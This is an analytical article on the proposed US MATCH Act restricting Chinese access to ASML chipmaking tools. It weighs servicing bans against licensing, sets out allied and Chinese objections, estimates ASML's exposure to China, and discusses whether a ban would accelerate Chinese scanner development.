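| Chipmakers named | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |

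Press reports give the allies' deadline as either 150 days or eight months because they describe different versions of the bill. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate's version still has 150 days, plus up to 90 more. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the shorter deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the longer one, with its extension, in late October. Chinese fabs could stock up before then. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion scanners a year, they could buy about 75 more in ten months.

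As of 6 December, the bill is not law and nobody has published the final text. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader to agree to include it in the defence bill. This is very probably right, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The same sources said that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

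### Servicing

A ban on servicing, unlike a ban on new sales, would affect the 340 or so scanners that China already has, because yields reportedly start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, software updates, training and advice by telephone or over the internet. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years.

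But a government can cut off servicing completely only once. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that Shanghai Aishengna, the new state-backed scanner maker, would then take over ASML's machines. It could hire ASML's local staff, take scanners apart and study the data they have recorded. A ban would put ASML's Chinese service engineers out of work, and a domestic competitor is eager to hire people who know how the machines fail.

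A licence requirement would avoid some of these problems. The American government could permit repairs at a fab that makes car chips and refuse them at SMIC's 7 nm lines, and it could still threaten to withdraw the permission later. ASML's engineers would also keep seeing what the machines are doing. However, someone has to tell the two kinds of fab apart, and Chinese buyers have been good at obscuring the difference.

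How much less strict a licence requirement would be than a ban depends on details that are not yet public. The June text requires only a licence for servicing, but one of its reporting clauses requires officials to certify that they review these applications under the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of denial. If the final bill keeps that clause, most servicing applications for the advanced fabs will be denied.

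### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors make a security argument and a commercial one. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that without these tools China will probably be unable to make its own chips for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). That claim is too strong, because the machines already in China would keep running for some time. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* adds that equal rules would stop allied companies from taking sales that American companies must refuse. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, told a Dutch newspaper that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

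Much of American industry disagrees. In October the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and the chip-equipment association SEMI asked Senate leaders to reconsider. They warned that technical definitions in a statute go out of date, that rigid rules would damage cooperation with allies, and that makers of Chinese substitutes would benefit.

The Dutch government objects above all to another country deciding what a Dutch company may export. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that both the cabinet and parliament have written to Congress.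 Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML's position as leverage, although American chipmakers need its machines as much as other chipmakers do. He plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

Whether the existing rules are enough depends on their purpose. They have kept EUV out of China. If they are also meant to limit China's production of 7 nm chips, the sales of the NXT:1980i are strong evidence against Jetten's claim. The Dutch could deal with both problems by tightening their own rules, but doing so under the threat of a foreign law would hardly look like a free decision.

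The European Commission supports the Dutch. Šefčovič, its trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian summary of a Politico report, says Šefčovič also privately asked EU ministers to be discreet, to avoid a backlash in Washington. When the Europeans complained to the White House, it told them the bill was Congress's idea. Pete Ricketts, the bill's main sponsor in the Senate, refused to change it for Europe's sake.

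*US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the state-run Global Times, presents China's case against the bill. It quotes Chinese academics who say the bill would damage supply chains and trust among America's allies, and its headline adds that restrictions only make China stronger. The Chinese government would have little reason to oppose the bill if it were sure of that, so it probably expects large losses first and any gains much later.

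### Would a ban speed up Chinese scanners?

The most common argument against the bill is that it would backfire by accelerating China's development of competing technology, as Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October. The Select Committee answers that China is already trying as hard as it can. In 2015, years before any broad controls, a state roadmap called for Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV by 2030. The national chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, and the committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could usefully spend more.

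This answer is good on the government's aims and money, but it leaves out the fabs. For years, Chinese chipmakers hardly dared to use domestic scanners while they could still buy ASML's, and a toolmaker learns most from machines running in a customer's fab. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they have lacked. The market figures fit this. Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, according to the committee, and Bernstein puts it at over a quarter this year. Export controls are not the only cause, because Beijing has also told fabs to buy Chinese tools.

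The history of EUV suggests that technical difficulty affects China's progress in making its own chipmaking machines more than demand does. China has been unable to import EUV machines since 2019, which should have given its engineers a strong incentive to build them, but it has still not made a chip with one of its own. Chinese companies have advanced furthest in etching and coating, where most fabs could still buy foreign machines.

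So a ban would probably bring good Chinese immersion scanners forward by some years, and leave China short of scanners until then. Suppose China would otherwise buy 50 a year from ASML and have equally good ones of its own by 2035, and a ban from 2027 brings that forward to 2032. China would then go without

5 × 50 = 250 scanners

between 2027 and 2032, and would be independent three years earlier. The numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Someone who thinks that the next five years of AI will matter most should favour the ban, and someone more worried about a lasting Chinese rival in the 2030s should be more doubtful. I find the first view more convincing at the present pace of AI, provided the ban really does stop deliveries and doesn't just set off another year of stockpiling.

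ASML's interests are different because it would lose sales immediately, face a stronger competitor sooner, and gain nothing from a slower Chinese AI industry. Dassen's argument may be right, but ASML would have reason to make it even if it were wrong.

### Older chips

Immersion scanners also print 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips. That looks high, since TSMC and others also make many of them, but China's share is large and growing. Without new scanners, China could not expand this production. The supply of older memory chips would suffer too, when memory is already scarce.

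Existing lines would keep running as long as ASML is allowed to service them, so the first effect would be slower growth in capacity. But China would also have to divide a fixed number of scanners between AI processors and other chips. If Beijing gave AI priority, fabs might move scanners from 28 nm lines to 7 nm ones, leaving carmakers abroad with fewer of the older chips they use.

The Select Committee regards China's growing share of older chips as a danger in itself and wants controls on the equipment used to make them too. It therefore sees slower growth in Chinese 28 nm production as a reason to support the ban. Someone else would still have to build the fabs that China did not, which takes years. The White House has reportedly asked Congress to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips, but that is hard to do with immersion scanners because the same machine can make both advanced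 and older chips.

### ASML's sales and research budget

Two figures for China's share of ASML's business in 2025 are in circulation. One is 29.1 per cent of total net sales, which includes servicing and upgrades. The other is 33 per cent of system sales, meaning new machines only. ASML's total sales were €32.7 billion, of which systems brought in about €24.5 billion:

- total: 0.291 × 32.7 ≈ €9.5 billion
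- systems: 0.33 × 24.5 ≈ €8.1 billion

The difference, about €1.4 billion, is roughly what ASML earned from servicing and upgrading machines in China. This is close to the usual estimate of the service revenue at risk, which IO+ gives as $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

Chinese sales help to pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead. ASML's gross profit is a little over half of its sales, so China contributed about €5 billion of gross profit in 2025, slightly more than the company's research budget of €4.7 billion. Losing the whole Chinese market would therefore harm ASML, but the MATCH Act would not cause that, because ASML could still sell dry DUV machines to most Chinese fabs and supply the foreign-owned plants in China.

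ASML is also less dependent on China than it was. China's share of its revenue was 36 per cent in 2024 and should be about 20 per cent in 2026, and ASML still expects more orders than it can fill. Peter Wennink, its former chief executive, said that if China were shut out completely, chipmakers would build the fabs somewhere else, perhaps after a "temporary hiccup". That is easier to believe during an AI boom than in a slump, when ASML could need Chinese orders to avoid cutting a research programme.

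Losing business in China would hurt other toolmakers more than it would hurt ASML. The committee's figures imply that Lam earned about 42 per cent of its revenue there in its 2024 financial year. Lam also has direct Chinese competitors, whose etching machines are much closer to its own than any Chinese scanner is to ASML's.
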